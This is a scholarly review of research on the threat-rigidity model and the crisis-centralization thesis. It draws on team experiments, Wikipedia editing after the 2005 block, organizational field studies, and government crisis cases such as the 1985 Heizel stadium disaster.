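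The results support both halves of the threat-rigidity model, and they support the half about control at least as strongly as the half about information. However, the evidence on control depends heavily on what team members said about their leader. The e-mails are a more objective measure, but deliberation may have dropped either because the leader cut the discussion short or because three people watching for signs of breathlessness wrote less to one another. In the second case, the drop reflects a loss of information rather than tighter control.

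The results probably differ from those of the tear-gas experiment largely because the leaders had different jobs. The head of operations had to direct two other people and combine what they knew, and so had something to take control of. The Navy students could only accept or reject an answer. The difference can't be explained by features the two threats shared: both were physical and imaginary, and good work would not have removed either. However, the Navy students knew tear-gas drills from experience, whereas few civilians can have expected to lose oxygen.

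In a second experiment, Kamphuis tested a remedy on 58 teams of officer cadets at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Some teams first received training in which they clarified each member's role and discussed how to combine their separate knowledge. Threat weakened transactive memory, coordination and the monitoring of one another's performance only in the untrained teams. The training helped members stay aware of one another, but the results don't show that it stops a leader from tightening control.

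Kamphuis also warned of a risk for armies that spread decisions and information widely. If threat pushes a unit in such an army back toward central command, authority may return to someone who no longer has the knowledge to use it. The unit could then perform worse than one that had always been hierarchical. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not compare the two kinds of unit.

### When members want a quick answer

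Some teams may also centralize because their members have a high need for closure, meaning they prefer a definite answer to continued doubt. *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (2003) reports two experiments on groups without a formal leader. In the first, groups whose members scored high on this need divided the conversation more unequally. Members with an autocratic style talked more and had more influence than less autocratic members.

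The first experiment measured the need for closure as a personality trait and involved no threat. But according to *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), the situation can also create this need, and either way it encourages autocratic leadership, pressure to agree and resistance to change. If so, a threat should centralize a team mainly when it makes members impatient for an answer. A deadline would do that more reliably than danger alone, which fits Hermann's definition of a crisis, since it includes short decision time.

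The Navy students were under threat too, but they didn't have to ask for another opinion because the partner's answer appeared on every slide. They could become more receptive without delaying a decision. In a team where each consultation takes ten minutes, the same anxiety might lead people to let the most decisive member choose. No experiment described here varied threat and consultation time separately, so this explanation remains untested.

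### Chinese Wikipedia after the 2005 block

Laboratory teams usually consist of strangers who face a simulated threat for about an hour. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study a real threat, in groups whose members had worked together before and would again. On 19 October 2005, the Chinese government blocked mainland access to Chinese Wikipedia without warning and kept the block in place for almost a year. Articles that had relied on mainland editors suddenly lost them, while other articles kept all their editors.

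The researchers treated the editors of each article as a team and compared the year before the block with the year after. They had to infer which editors were on the mainland from whether they had worked during any of the blocks, whether they wrote in simplified or traditional characters, and what time of day they were active. When tested on anonymous editors whose locations were known from their network addresses, the method identified every mainland editor, but about a quarter of those it labeled as blocked were from elsewhere.

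Zhang and colleagues measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every editor makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 as a single editor makes nearly all of them. They adjusted it for the number of editors and edits. If five editors make one edit each to an article and a sixth makes 20, the unadjusted coefficient is 0.63.

Across 49,945 articles, those that lost at least one editor did not centralize any more than those that lost none. The estimated difference was 0.0007, with a standard error four times as large. The researchers found a pattern only when they compared the affected articles by B, the share of earlier edits that the blocked editors had made. The estimated effect on centralization was about 0.392B − 0.390B², which peaks at roughly 0.10 on the Gini scale when B is close to 0.5 and falls to almost nothing when the blocked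 editors had made all the edits.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to turnover. Once an article had lost the editors who made more than half of its earlier edits, most of its editors were usually newcomers who had not been there for the shock and had no reason to unite in response. Zhang and colleagues regard the result as support for threat rigidity in real groups, since centralization rose with moderate shocks.

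The support is weaker than that, because an editor who makes many edits does not necessarily have authority over an article. One editor may correct 20 commas while another settles a dispute about the article's contents in a single sentence. The remaining editors may also have done a larger share of the work simply because their colleagues had left. And if a shock alone made groups centralize, the affected articles should have differed, at least on average, from those that lost no editors.

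Conflict changed more clearly. The share of edits that undid someone else's work fell by 2.2 percentage points on affected articles and rose by 2.5 points on the others. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign of the greater cohesion that the 1981 model predicts under an outside threat. But the affected articles had been more contentious before the block, and the block may have removed one side of the disputes by shutting out mainland editors.

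### Teams at work

Employees can look for help outside their team, which laboratory groups generally can't. Choi, Sung and Kim (2010), in *How Do Groups React to Unexpected Threats?*, collected accounts of 30 crises from 108 people in sales, finance, planning and other teams at five large Korean corporations. Each team chose an event from the previous year that met Hermann's definition of a crisis. About 90 percent of the crises had causes outside the team. How well a team coped depended strongly on its dealings with outsiders, such as senior managers, other departments and customers.

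The study has no comparison with calm periods and relies on people's memories, so it can't show whether leaders gained influence. It does show teams' contact with outsiders, which the laboratory leaves out. A sales team that loses its main supplier may talk less among itself and more with the purchasing department, and a researcher who recorded only the team's own meetings would conclude that it was using less information. Appealing to senior managers may also move a decision out of the team without changing anyone's influence inside it.

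More recent work addresses related questions. *The role of teamwork on team performance in extreme military environments* compares teams preparing for dangerous missions with teams preparing for ordinary ones, to see whether the first group develops better teamwork and keeps it once deployed. Teamwork is a separate question from who makes the decisions. *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, which concerns executives during the COVID-19 pandemic, treats the gap in power between a chief executive and the other executives as a condition that shapes the firm's response. It doesn't examine whether the threat widened the gap. In their 2025 review, DeBode and Mazzei complain that researchers often invoke threat rigidity without keeping to its assumptions, and they call for studies that follow its effects over time.

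### Narrowed information or narrowed control?

Team experiments provide stronger evidence that threat narrows information than that it narrows control. Gladstein and Reilly found narrowed information without centralization, and later work on team perspective and transactive memory suggests why information narrows. Among the direct tests of narrowed control, only the low-oxygen experiment clearly supports it, and the tear-gas experiment suggests the opposite.

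The tear-gas result also fits poorly with the claim about information, since stressed participants made more use of what their partner told them. But they received that information without any effort. The evacuation planners had to open messages, notice what mattered and pass it on, and they did less of this under threat. Threat may therefore reduce the effort people put into finding and sharing information while leaving them willing, or even eager, to use what reaches them.

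Attention can narrow in each member separately, whatever the team's structure, but control can narrow only if someone is in a position to take influence and the others give it up. Narrowed control should therefore depend much more than narrowed attention on whether the team has a leader with work to direct. Researchers could test this by putting teams with and without an appointed leader under the same threat. They would need to record whose suggestions changed the decision, because a team can keep sharing decisions equally while all its members miss the same warning.

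## Field studies of threatened firms, schools and public agencies, 1987 onward

Companies, schools and government offices are a better place to look for centralization under threat than many laboratory teams, because they have managers with decision rights and subordinates who can lose theirs. But researchers can rarely choose which organizations face a threat. They usually compare troubled organizations with ones that are doing well, and the two groups may have differed long before the trouble began.

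Studies also differ in what they count as a threat. Researchers have used falling revenue, approaching bankruptcy, layoffs, government sanctions and the loss of trade secrets. Most measured only one part of the 1981 model, often indirectly.

### Colleges with falling revenue

In 1987, Kim Cameron, David Whetten and Myung Kim published a study of decline, meaning a substantial fall in resources, in American colleges and universities. They looked for a dozen harmful traits that earlier writers had associated with decline, such as centralization, resistance to change, low morale and the scapegoating of leaders. Declining colleges had more of these traits than growing ones. But colleges with stable resources resembled the declining ones, which counts against the view that threat produced the traits. Growth may hide such problems, because a college with new money every year can settle a dispute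 by giving something to both sides.

In *Maintaining Effectiveness Amid Downsizing and Decline in Institutions of Higher Education*, Cameron and Smart (1997) used answers from 927 trustees, 1,321 administrators and 1,158 department heads at 334 four-year colleges to rate each college on nine dimensions of effectiveness and check for 12 dysfunctional traits. Colleges in financial difficulty could remain effective as long as the traits did not emerge, but were less effective where they did. This supports Sutcliffe and Vogus's objection that threat does not inevitably lead to rigidity. It is weaker evidence that rigidity reduces effectiveness, since staff have more to quarrel about when a college is already performing badly.

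In *Organizational resilience*, Moran tried to measure rigidity with a survey scale. Administrators at 141 small private colleges answered 60 questions about how their college had responded to its circumstances and how effective it was. Moran grouped the questions using factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. Two of the factors described a rigid response. One combined reduced innovation, low morale and leaders' loss of credibility, and the other combined scapegoating of leaders, interest-group activity and conflict.

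Neither label refers to who makes decisions or how much information the decision makers use. The second factor looks more like the other half of the 1981 model, in which a group that blames itself or expects to fail turns against its leader and control loosens. A college could therefore score high on this scale while its president was losing control.

Moran found that decline alone did not make colleges less effective. During decline, avoidance, defined as skepticism toward new ideas, was associated with greater job satisfaction among faculty and administrators. Moran classed avoidance as a form of resilience, although another researcher could easily have classed it as rigidity. Moran also tested many combinations of factors and outcomes, so some of the positive results may be due to chance.

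### Firms close to bankruptcy

Richard D'Aveni's 1989 work on centralization in firms before bankruptcy is part of the usual evidence for the organizational half of the threat-rigidity model. Hambrick and D'Aveni (1992), in *Top Team Deterioration as Part of the Downward Spiral*, compared 57 large companies that went bankrupt with 57 similar companies that survived. The failing companies' top management teams differed in composition from those of the survivors, and the differences grew over time.

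Matching each bankrupt company with a survivor helps to rule out explanations that apply to both, such as a bad year for the whole industry, but it doesn't show whether the weak team or the weak company came first. Suppose a chief executive made nearly every decision in the two years before a bankruptcy. The executive may have taken control because the company was in danger, as the 1981 model predicts. But the company may also have been in danger because the executive had always ignored everyone else. Or the best managers may have seen trouble coming and left, leaving fewer people to share the decisions. The company's records for those two years would look much the same in all three cases. The growing differences that Hambrick and D'Aveni found suggest that failure changes the team, but they are also compatible with a poor team making matters steadily worse.

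In 1998, Vincent Barker and Mark Mone examined how a shift toward a more centralized and formal structure related to changes of strategy in declining firms that were attempting turnarounds. Like other studies of recovery, theirs left out firms that collapsed too early to attempt one.

The resulting error can be large. If half of 100 threatened firms centralize, and 30 of those fail but only 10 of the others do, a researcher who arrives afterwards will find 20 centralized firms and 40 that are not. It will look as if only a third of threatened firms centralize, when half did. If centralization had instead helped firms survive, the researcher would overestimate how common it is.

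Cost-cutting is hard to interpret even in a complete sample. The 1981 model treats it as part of the rigid response, but it may be what the firm needs. Barker and Duhaime (1997), in *Strategic Change in the Turnaround Process*, noted that early writers considered a new strategy central to recovery, whereas later large-sample studies mostly associated recovery with cutbacks that raised efficiency. They proposed that the amount of strategic change in a successful turnaround varies systematically from firm to firm, and their data supported this. A manager who cuts costs may therefore have been right that the strategy was sound and the expenses too high. A researcher can't call the cuts rigid without knowing what alternatives the manager considered, which financial accounts don't record.

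### Layoffs at an electronics company

A study that follows one organization over time avoids some of these problems by comparing the organization with its own past. Amabile and Conti (1999) could do this in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* partly by luck, because in January 1993 they had surveyed employees of a large American electronics company for an earlier project. About four months later, the company's chairman announced a restructuring that would cut 12 to 15 percent of its workforce of over 30,000, citing disappointing profits and a radical shift in its main market.

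Amabile and Conti surveyed new random samples of employees in July 1994, when the layoffs were about 60 percent complete, in December 1994, as they were ending, and in May 1995. Altogether, 754 people rated statements about their work on a scale from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true). Amabile and Conti suggested that each part of the threat-rigidity model should affect particular ratings, and the table shows some of these suggested effects beside the scores.

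| Part of the model | Rating it should affect | Jan 1993 | July 1994 | Dec 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization | Freedom in one's work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Conserving resources | Sufficient resources | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.89 |
| Restriction of information | Organizational encouragement of creativity | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Restriction of information | Support from the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
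| Familiar routines | Organizational impediments to creativity | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| (outcome) | Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |

By July 1994, every rating had moved in the direction the model predicts. The ratings linked to information fell about twice as far as the rating for freedom, the survey's closest measure of centralization. The team experiments also found stronger evidence for narrowed information than for centralization. But freedom in daily work only roughly indicates who has the authority to make decisions. An engineer can feel less free because of a tight deadline, or fail to notice that a director has taken over every large decision.

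Freedom and resources were back above their original levels by May 1995, but creativity was not. Lost autonomy and scarce resources therefore can't fully explain the drop in creativity, at least in its later stages. Support from work groups and the sense of doing challenging work also stayed low, and these two factors may have mattered more.

The company's records are consistent with the survey. From the year the downsizing began to the next, the workforce shrank by 15 percent and invention disclosures, which are employees' reports of new inventions, fell by 24 percent, or about 11 percent per employee. Patent applications fell only in proportion to the workforce, but they take a long time to prepare, so they would reflect a loss of ideas later.

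Employees who expected their department to shrink in the coming year reported less creativity, as did those whose work groups had broken up, but the amount by which a department had already shrunk did not predict creativity. The greater effect of expected cuts fits the definition of a threat as expected harm, and would explain why a quick, final round of layoffs might do less damage than a long series of small ones. The effect was modest. Together, the three measures of downsizing explained about 4 percent of the variation in creativity ratings.

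Amabile and Conti presented the threat-rigidity model as a guide for future research and did not measure threat or centralization directly. The company also faced a new market throughout, which could have made old skills less useful and work less creative even without layoffs. People who had left may have differed from those who stayed and answered the survey.

### Who keeps their job

Layoffs can also make an organization more rigid by changing who works there. *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, by Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, examined a North American technology company that had staked a great deal on a new flagship product. Before the company announced that sales were poor, 186 employees rated their own creativity. Some saw themselves as good at adapting existing ideas, which the researchers called incremental creativity, and others as proposing radically new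 ways of working. About two months later, after the announcement, managers rated everyone's performance. Two months after that, the company laid off about a third of its staff.

Employees who reported more incremental creativity received better performance ratings (standardized coefficient of .23), and those who reported more radical creativity received worse ones (−.22). Higher ratings made people more likely to keep their jobs. The company thus tended to lose the people who proposed radical ideas when its existing product had failed. According to press reports, some of its managers had warned internally that the product had problems.

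The company study had no comparison with normal times, so its results may only reflect that managers always prefer modest suggestions. Halinski and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments, with 410 and 565 participants, who imagined rating an employee of a threatened firm. In the first, some participants instead read that the product had succeeded. The experiments supported the finding that threat lowers ratings of radically creative employees. The results for incremental creativity were less clear and depended on the managers' own preferences about creativity.

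### Schools under sanctions and agencies with less money

The US No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 threatened schools with increasingly severe sanctions if their pupils repeatedly missed targets on standardized tests. Brad Olsen and Dena Sexton (2009) interviewed six teachers at one California high school, who described tighter control, pressure to conform and less room for their own ideas. Olsen and Sexton interpreted this as threat rigidity. In Alan Daly's survey of California schools, published the same year, staff in schools under sanctions reported more rigid responses than staff in other schools. They reported less rigidity where they trusted one another and leaders let them take part in decisions.

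Both studies rely on what staff said, and people who resent a policy may describe its effects harshly. More importantly, the policy required some of the changes. If a district tells a failing school to adopt a set reading program, its teachers lose discretion even if nobody in the school feels threatened. Schools under sanctions also tended to have poorer pupils and less experienced teachers. Comparing schools that narrowly missed a target with schools that narrowly met it would remove much of this difference, because the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

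Staffing figures can be a misleading measure of centralization in public agencies after budget cuts. In 1979, John Freeman showed that school districts' administrative staff grew quickly when the districts grew but remained stable when they shrank. Freeman and Michael Hannan had earlier suggested a political explanation, that the people who choose the cuts usually work in administration themselves. Other researchers have argued that an agency short of money needs its administrators to find new funding. In either case, a district that loses teachers but keeps its administrators may look more centralized even though no decisions have moved to a higher level.

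It also matters whether managers can predict the cuts. An agency can plan for losing 3 percent of its budget every year much more easily than for a 5 percent rise followed by a 10 percent cut. Samina Karim, Timothy Carroll and Chris Long (2016) found that American medical companies were less likely to reorganize in response to changing resources when their environment was turbulent. This is not necessarily a sign of rigidity, because waiting is sensible when the next change may reverse the last one and force a company to reorganize again.

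### Innovation under threat and rigidity during growth

Some threatened firms do the opposite of what the model predicts. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow studied makers of carburetors, which mixed fuel and air in car engines until electronic fuel injection replaced them. As fuel injection threatened their business, these firms tried new designs and recombined what they knew, and their products improved unexpectedly fast. Furr and Snow call this a last gasp. They studied every firm in the industry over twenty years, so the result can't come from leaving out the firms that failed.

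Whether this burst of invention contradicts the 1981 model depends on what counts as a familiar response, since the firms were inventing better carburetors. Furr and Snow note that such a burst can give established firms false hope, although it can also defeat the new technology. These firms would count as flexible if rigidity were measured by patents or performance, but might count as rigid if it were measured by the technology they invested in. Later research on newspapers and the internet made a similar distinction.

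The carburetor makers also show that firms may respond to threats in different ways. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* compared a model in which threats lead directly to certain actions with one in which the response also depends on the organization's characteristics. In both models, threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. This suggests that managers' responses to opportunities are not simply the reverse of their responses to threats.

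Rigidity can also appear where business is going well. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five young Australian firms founded shortly before the global financial crisis. The five were among a minority of Australian firms that grew rapidly while much of the world economy shrank. Much of their stress came from their own growth and was largely independent of outside conditions. Muurlink and colleagues argue that rigidity can cause a crisis as well as result from one. They suggest that an inflexible approach to managing employees' performance is likely to create further stress.

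Five firms are too few to show how common this is, and none of them was in decline. But if rigid management creates stress, a survey correlation between the two doesn't establish whether threatened managers became rigid or rigid managers made their firms harder to run. Rapid growth may also call for more rules for ordinary reasons, since a firm of 200 people usually can't approve expenses by conversation the way a firm of 20 can.

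### Court rulings as a natural experiment

Randomly choosing which firms to threaten would best solve these problems. A quasi-experiment approximates this with an outside event that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. Asija and Ringov (2025), in *How the threat of knowledge loss drives firms' R&D dynamism*, used decisions by American state courts as such an event.

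The decisions concerned the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a legal rule that can prevent an employee from joining a rival on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead them to reveal trade secrets. When a court rejects it, companies have a harder time stopping employees from taking what they know to a competitor. Qiu and Wang, in *Does Knowledge Protection Benefit Shareholders?*, found that share prices rose more than expected around the day a state adopted the doctrine, and fell around the day a state rejected it.

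Asija and Ringov followed publicly listed manufacturing firms between 1991 and 2015, a period in which courts in fourteen states rejected the doctrine at different times. Their measure of rigidity was a fall in R&D dynamism, roughly how much a firm changes its research and development over time. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms over the same years:

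effect = (after − before, affected firms) − (after − before, unaffected firms)

Suppose that dynamism falls from 10 to 7 in states that reject the doctrine, and from 12 to 11 elsewhere. The estimated effect is −3 − (−1), or −2. The affected firms' lower starting level doesn't matter, and a recession that hit every state equally would cancel out. Because the courts acted in different years, a single national event is unlikely to explain the result. Unlike a bankruptcy, a ruling in someone else's lawsuit does not result from how a firm is managed. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the rulings, which nobody can observe directly.

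The rulings reduced R&D dynamism, as Asija and Ringov had predicted. The reduction was greater in firms that faced more competition, and smaller in firms with spare money and in firms better at absorbing outside knowledge.

This is the most convincing field evidence that a threat can cause firms to change less, but it is less clear that threat rigidity was the reason. A new project is worth less if a rival can hire away the engineers who know about it, so a calm, well-informed manager would also hesitate to start it. Such a manager would hesitate more where competition is strong and less where money is plentiful, so the differences between firms fit a reasoned decision almost as well as a rigid one. The study also did not measure whether the firms centralized. Measuring that would require records of who approved research projects before and after each ruling.

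Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, found that inventors' output fell in states that adopted the doctrine, which gave employers more protection. Output fell partly because firms kept inventions secret instead of patenting them, and perhaps also because inventors had less to gain when they couldn't easily change jobs. This is consistent with the finding that removing the protection makes a firm's R&D less dynamic, because the two results concern different outcomes. But since innovation can fall in either case, not every fall should be treated as a sign of threat.

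### What researchers mean by rigidity

In a 2025 review with Ashley Gangloff and Ruixiang Song, DeBode and Mazzei found that researchers had used the theory loosely and developed it little in four decades. A faithful test would follow every step from threat to familiar response. A study that shows only that innovation fell after bad news has observed the first and last steps and assumed the narrowing of information or control between them.

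*Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025), a study of 95 Scandinavian managers, uses "rigidity" in two different senses. Drawing on the review, it first explains rigidity as a return to earlier methods rather than a lack of action. It also says that rigidity does not come directly from poor strategic thinking or resistance to change. A few sentences later, it describes rigidity as an inability to act. The difference matters for measurement because a company that responds to falling sales with its third large round of layoffs in ten years is clearly acting, so it is rigid only in the first sense.

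DeBode and Mazzei also call for research on what strengthens or weakens the effect and when a rigid response is appropriate, and for more advanced methods that can follow rigidity across individuals, groups and organizations. Most of the field studies have used either surveys, which can measure control but provide little evidence about causes, or company data, which can reveal causes but rarely record who made the decisions. Repeatedly surveying the same managers before and after a ruling like those of the state courts would provide evidence about both control and causes, as long as the surveys began before anyone knew which firms would face the threat.

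## The crisis-centralization thesis in public administration, 1989 onward

Records of government crises often show who made a decision more clearly than company accounts do, because parliaments and official inquiries ask who gave which order and when. In the Netherlands, the political scientist Uriel Rosenthal began studying such crises in the early 1980s and later founded a crisis research center at Leiden University. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers recount in *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (2024) that the center's researchers found a good deal of improvisation, tension between agencies and decentralized decision-making.

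In 1989, Rosenthal and two colleagues defined a crisis by severe threat, time pressure and high uncertainty. Hermann's earlier definition used surprise instead of uncertainty. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but a hostage-taking in its second week fits the 1989 definition more easily, because its outcome is still uncertain though it no longer surprises anyone.

In *Crisis Decision Making*, Paul 't Hart, Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin (1993) then reexamined the crisis-centralization thesis, which had become a standard assumption in research and emergency planning.

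### What the thesis claims

't Hart and colleagues found that writers had used "centralization" for three developments. The best documented was Hermann's, in which decisions move to a small group. Studies of international crises repeatedly found that a few top officials and their closest advisers made the critical choices. These groups work informally. Hannes Adomeit, who studied Soviet behavior in crises, observed that leaders short of time confer only with their most trusted and powerful colleagues and put off criticism until the crisis is over.

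Central government may also take over from cities, provinces or states. In the United States, a presidential disaster declaration brings in the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the response. Some countries legally define a disaster as an event that needs hierarchical coordination, so finding centralization in every official disaster there is not evidence for the thesis. Central government may be reluctant to take responsibility for events outside that definition, even when they affect the whole country. Rosenthal's comparison of Dutch crises showed that outside help also brings political interference, which can upset relations between levels of government long after the emergency.

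The third development is crisis government, in which leaders gain special powers. They may get these powers from an emergency clause in the constitution or take them when they see an opportunity. Parliament is supposed to rally behind the executive, and Rosenthal found that it scrutinized the response less as a crisis intensified. Defenders of this arrangement accept some risk of abuse because they fear an executive that cannot act. Many police forces follow a similar doctrine in large operations, using a strict command hierarchy and telling junior officers only what they need to know.

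The thesis makes two claims, that governments centralize in a crisis and that they should, and each needs different evidence. Even if every government centralized, doing so could still make every crisis worse. In practice the claims are hard to separate, because officials who believe in central control write it into laws and contingency plans, which other officials then follow. If a minister opens a crisis center because the handbook requires it, that is not evidence that threat by itself causes centralization.

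A crisis center can be open while others run the response. 't Hart and colleagues complained that researchers had concentrated on leaders and neglected the people at the scene. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium. The captains of nearby ships, who held no government rank, started a rescue on their own initiative. The master of the largest vessel coordinated it, defying the government's attempts to do so. A hastily assembled group of politicians and administrators could do little more than follow the news, handle the press and control the crowds of volunteers.

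### Seven alternatives to centralization

't Hart and colleagues described seven other ways governments and agencies respond to crises. One is informal decentralization, in which decisions shift to lower levels without any plan or rule providing for it. This can happen because people near the problem understand it better. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, flight managers on the ground still hoped for a Moon landing, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, were more aware of the damage. Managers at first centralized control but gradually gave the crew a larger part in bringing the ship home. The ground and crew ended up negotiating which decisions each would make, so "decentralization" slightly overstates the change.

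Informal decentralization can also happen because the official route is too slow. In the early 1980s, the Netherlands had 148 local police forces, most of them small or medium-sized, and riots often broke out without warning. A commander who needed reinforcements was supposed to go through the mayor to the provincial governor, who would decide after consulting the Home Office. Commanders instead called other forces directly and got permission afterwards. Dynes and Quarantelli, studying American disasters, had reported the same habit of acting first and seeking approval later.

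Authority can also remain decentralized in a crisis because the center has too much to do. In December 1975, South Moluccan militants held a train at Wijster in the Netherlands and had already killed two hostages when sympathizers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. National plans made central government and the judicial authorities responsible for responding to terrorism, but with the ministers' crisis center under great pressure, Amsterdam's mayor took a prominent part in handling the consulate siege.

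't Hart and colleagues give a weaker example from the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when President Nixon was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and left much of the American response to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. This moved decisions down a level, but Kissinger was one of the most powerful people in Washington, so the case fits the claim that a very small group takes charge just as well.

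Formal decentralization, by contrast, is planned. American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike on Washington would kill the leaders who could order a nuclear response. Presidents since Eisenhower therefore authorized some military commanders to launch a counterattack if such a strike disabled the capital. This arrangement keeps the system from failing completely if it loses a single decision-maker, but it also creates a danger because more people can start a nuclear exchange.

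Rivalry between agencies can leave a crisis response without an effective center. An agency that performs badly in an emergency may lose its budget or even its existence, so each has a reason to assert itself. Some agencies have also never worked together. The US armed services competed destructively while planning the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages from Iran. 't Hart and colleagues did not consider rivalry always harmful, however, and suggested that a crisis center is often a meeting place for officials who disagree.

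Researchers who look only for orders and actions will miss cases where the most important choice is a deliberate decision to hold back, or one that nobody makes, as sometimes happens. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that it mattered little whether a Soviet missile came from Cuba or from Moscow. If President Kennedy had accepted this, the United States might have calmly decided to do nothing.

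Inaction can also result from paralysis. During unrest in Amsterdam in June 1966, Mayor Van Hall received increasingly urgent notes reporting that an angry crowd had turned on a newspaper's offices. He neither acted nor told the advisers in the room about them. The crowd, mostly construction workers, had gone to lunch by the time someone intervened, so the worst danger had already passed.

People on the spot may instead act without waiting for orders, which 't Hart and colleagues call situational dominance. In November 1989, East German border guards faced huge crowds after an impromptu television announcement about freer travel, and opened the Berlin Wall. The guards made this decision, which had enormous consequences, because the crowds left them hardly any time to refer it to their superiors. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Bhopal chemical plant also improvised,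 but they did not prevent the accidents there.

The last pattern is strategic evasion, in which leaders insist that a crisis is someone else's responsibility. Margaret Thatcher's government treated the British miners' strike of 1984–1985 as a matter of law and order, which moved the burden to the police and courts.

### When each response should appear

't Hart and colleagues turned these observations into eight hypotheses. They expected the response to depend on how much time people think they have, whether they work at the top or on the scene, and how the organization ran before the crisis. They called organizations with formal chains of command "mechanistic" and those that work through flexible project teams "pragmatic."

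| Time pressure | Organization before the crisis | Response at the top | Response on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mechanistic | Further centralization | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal decentralization or strategic evasion | Situational dominance |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralization and agency rivalry | Planned procedures and agency rivalry |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal decentralization and agency rivalry | Varied local action and agency rivalry |

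The model is closer to the original thesis than the list of alternatives suggests. It predicts centralization at the top in most government crises, because most ministries and police forces have formal chains of command. It also predicts that lower-ranking staff in these organizations will freeze when time is short, and that agencies will quarrel less when they have only minutes or hours to act than after the urgency fades.

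### The Heizel stadium disaster

On 29 May 1985, about 50,000 people came to the Heizel stadium in Brussels for the European Cup football final between Liverpool and Juventus. English supporters stood in sections X and Y. The organizers had intended the neighboring section, Z, for Belgian spectators, but many Italians had got tickets for it. Before the match, English supporters attacked the people in section Z, who panicked in the crush. Thirty-nine people died and about 450 were injured.

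Claes and Suykerbuyk (1985) write in *Parlementair onderzoek naar de oorzaken, de omstandigheden en de lessen*, the report of Belgium's parliamentary inquiry, that the Brussels police guarded one half of the stadium and the gendarmerie, a national police force, guarded the other. A wire fence about two meters high separated section Z from the English supporters, along a corridor about a meter wide where gendarmes were to stand. The small gates from the terraces to the pitch did not open from the inside.

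The confrontation built up over about 25 minutes. According to 't Hart and colleagues, several constables and junior officers of the gendarmerie saw signs of serious trouble but took no decisive action. They had no specific orders to intervene, and their instructions were vague about what might go wrong. They could not reach the commander responsible for their part of the stadium, and the chain of command barred them from contacting anyone higher up.

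An official of the Belgian football union described the same problem to the inquiry. At about 6:25 p.m., he noticed trouble near section Z and sent a colleague to insist that the gendarmes form the cordon he had asked for. The colleague found gendarmes, but none could say where their chief was. The official then went to look and found no commander either. The mass charges began 15 to 30 minutes later. The official had met two gendarmerie officers at the planning meetings and did not know which officer would be in charge on the night. When he had asked about deployment some years earlier, he was told it was none of his business.

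This witness had an interest in stressing the gendarmerie's failings, because the inquiry was also examining how the football union's ticket sales had let so many Italians into section Z. But the testimony is consistent with the later research on the main point, that the people who needed the commander could not find him.

Of the officers' three difficulties, only the ban on going over the commander's head comes from centralization itself. Better planning could have made the instructions clearer, and a radio link or a named deputy could have dealt with the commander's absence. The ban turned that absence into a breakdown of the whole chain of command. Even with freedom to act, though, there might have been too few officers. The football official had asked for a gendarme on each of the terrace's 70 to 80 steps, but remembered seeing about a dozen.

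After the deaths, officials gathered informally in the stadium's VIP lounge and let the match go ahead. They wanted to keep the crowd inside while police reinforcements arrived from all over Belgium. Nobody considered stopping the television broadcast, although it did nothing to contain the crowd and many viewers thought it callous. The public prosecutor and the justice minister reluctantly decided against arrests on the spot because the police were too few and the crowd was aggressive. Prosecutors later had to identify suspects from videotape, which was slow, expensive and only partly successful.

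The interior minister, Charles-Ferdinand Nothomb, was at home in Brussels and decided not to go to the stadium. He judged that the officials there were better placed to decide about the match and promised to take responsibility for their decision. The press and parliament accused him of indifference, and an unemotional television interview from his apartment a few hours later made matters worse. 't Hart and colleagues observed that the critics seemed uninterested in whether his restraint had helped.

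The political consequences lasted for months. In July, The Press reported in *Belgian Minister under siege for soccer riot* (1985) that Nothomb had survived a parliamentary vote, but that his Liberal coalition partners urged him to resign. The government had used a procedural device to avoid a direct vote on his responsibility, and the whole opposition walked out. In a review of the year in Belgian politics, *Overzicht van het Belgische politiek gebeuren in 1985*, Deweerdt (1986) writes that the government stumbled over the aftermath of the disaster and that early elections followed in October.

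### Three paradoxes

Leaders take control partly to relieve an overstretched response, but this can overload them too, as Smart and Vertinsky had warned. The ministers dealing with the train at Wijster had little capacity left for a second siege. The psychologist Karl Weick warned in 1988 that the person in authority is not necessarily the best person to handle a crisis, so contraction of authority may reduce the skill applied to it. In the same year, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli advised officials to ask more than they tell, and to delegate at the height of an emergency, when most plans call for central control.

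The public may also punish a leader for useful restraint. If Nothomb had rushed to the stadium and overruled the people who knew the situation, he might have done harm and still looked responsible. Politicians who expect this reaction have a reason to take charge whether or not it helps. Governments could then centralize in nearly every crisis even if doing so were usually a mistake, and how often they centralize would be weak evidence that it works.

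Heizel is imperfect evidence for this paradox, because Nothomb faced blame both for staying at home and for security failures at the stadium. The parliamentary motion concerned the security failures, many of which preceded his decision to stay at home, so a minister who had gone to Heizel might have faced the same calls to resign. Voters did not punish the coalition, which went from 113 to 115 of the 212 seats in the lower house after a campaign that Deweerdt describes as mainly about economic policy.

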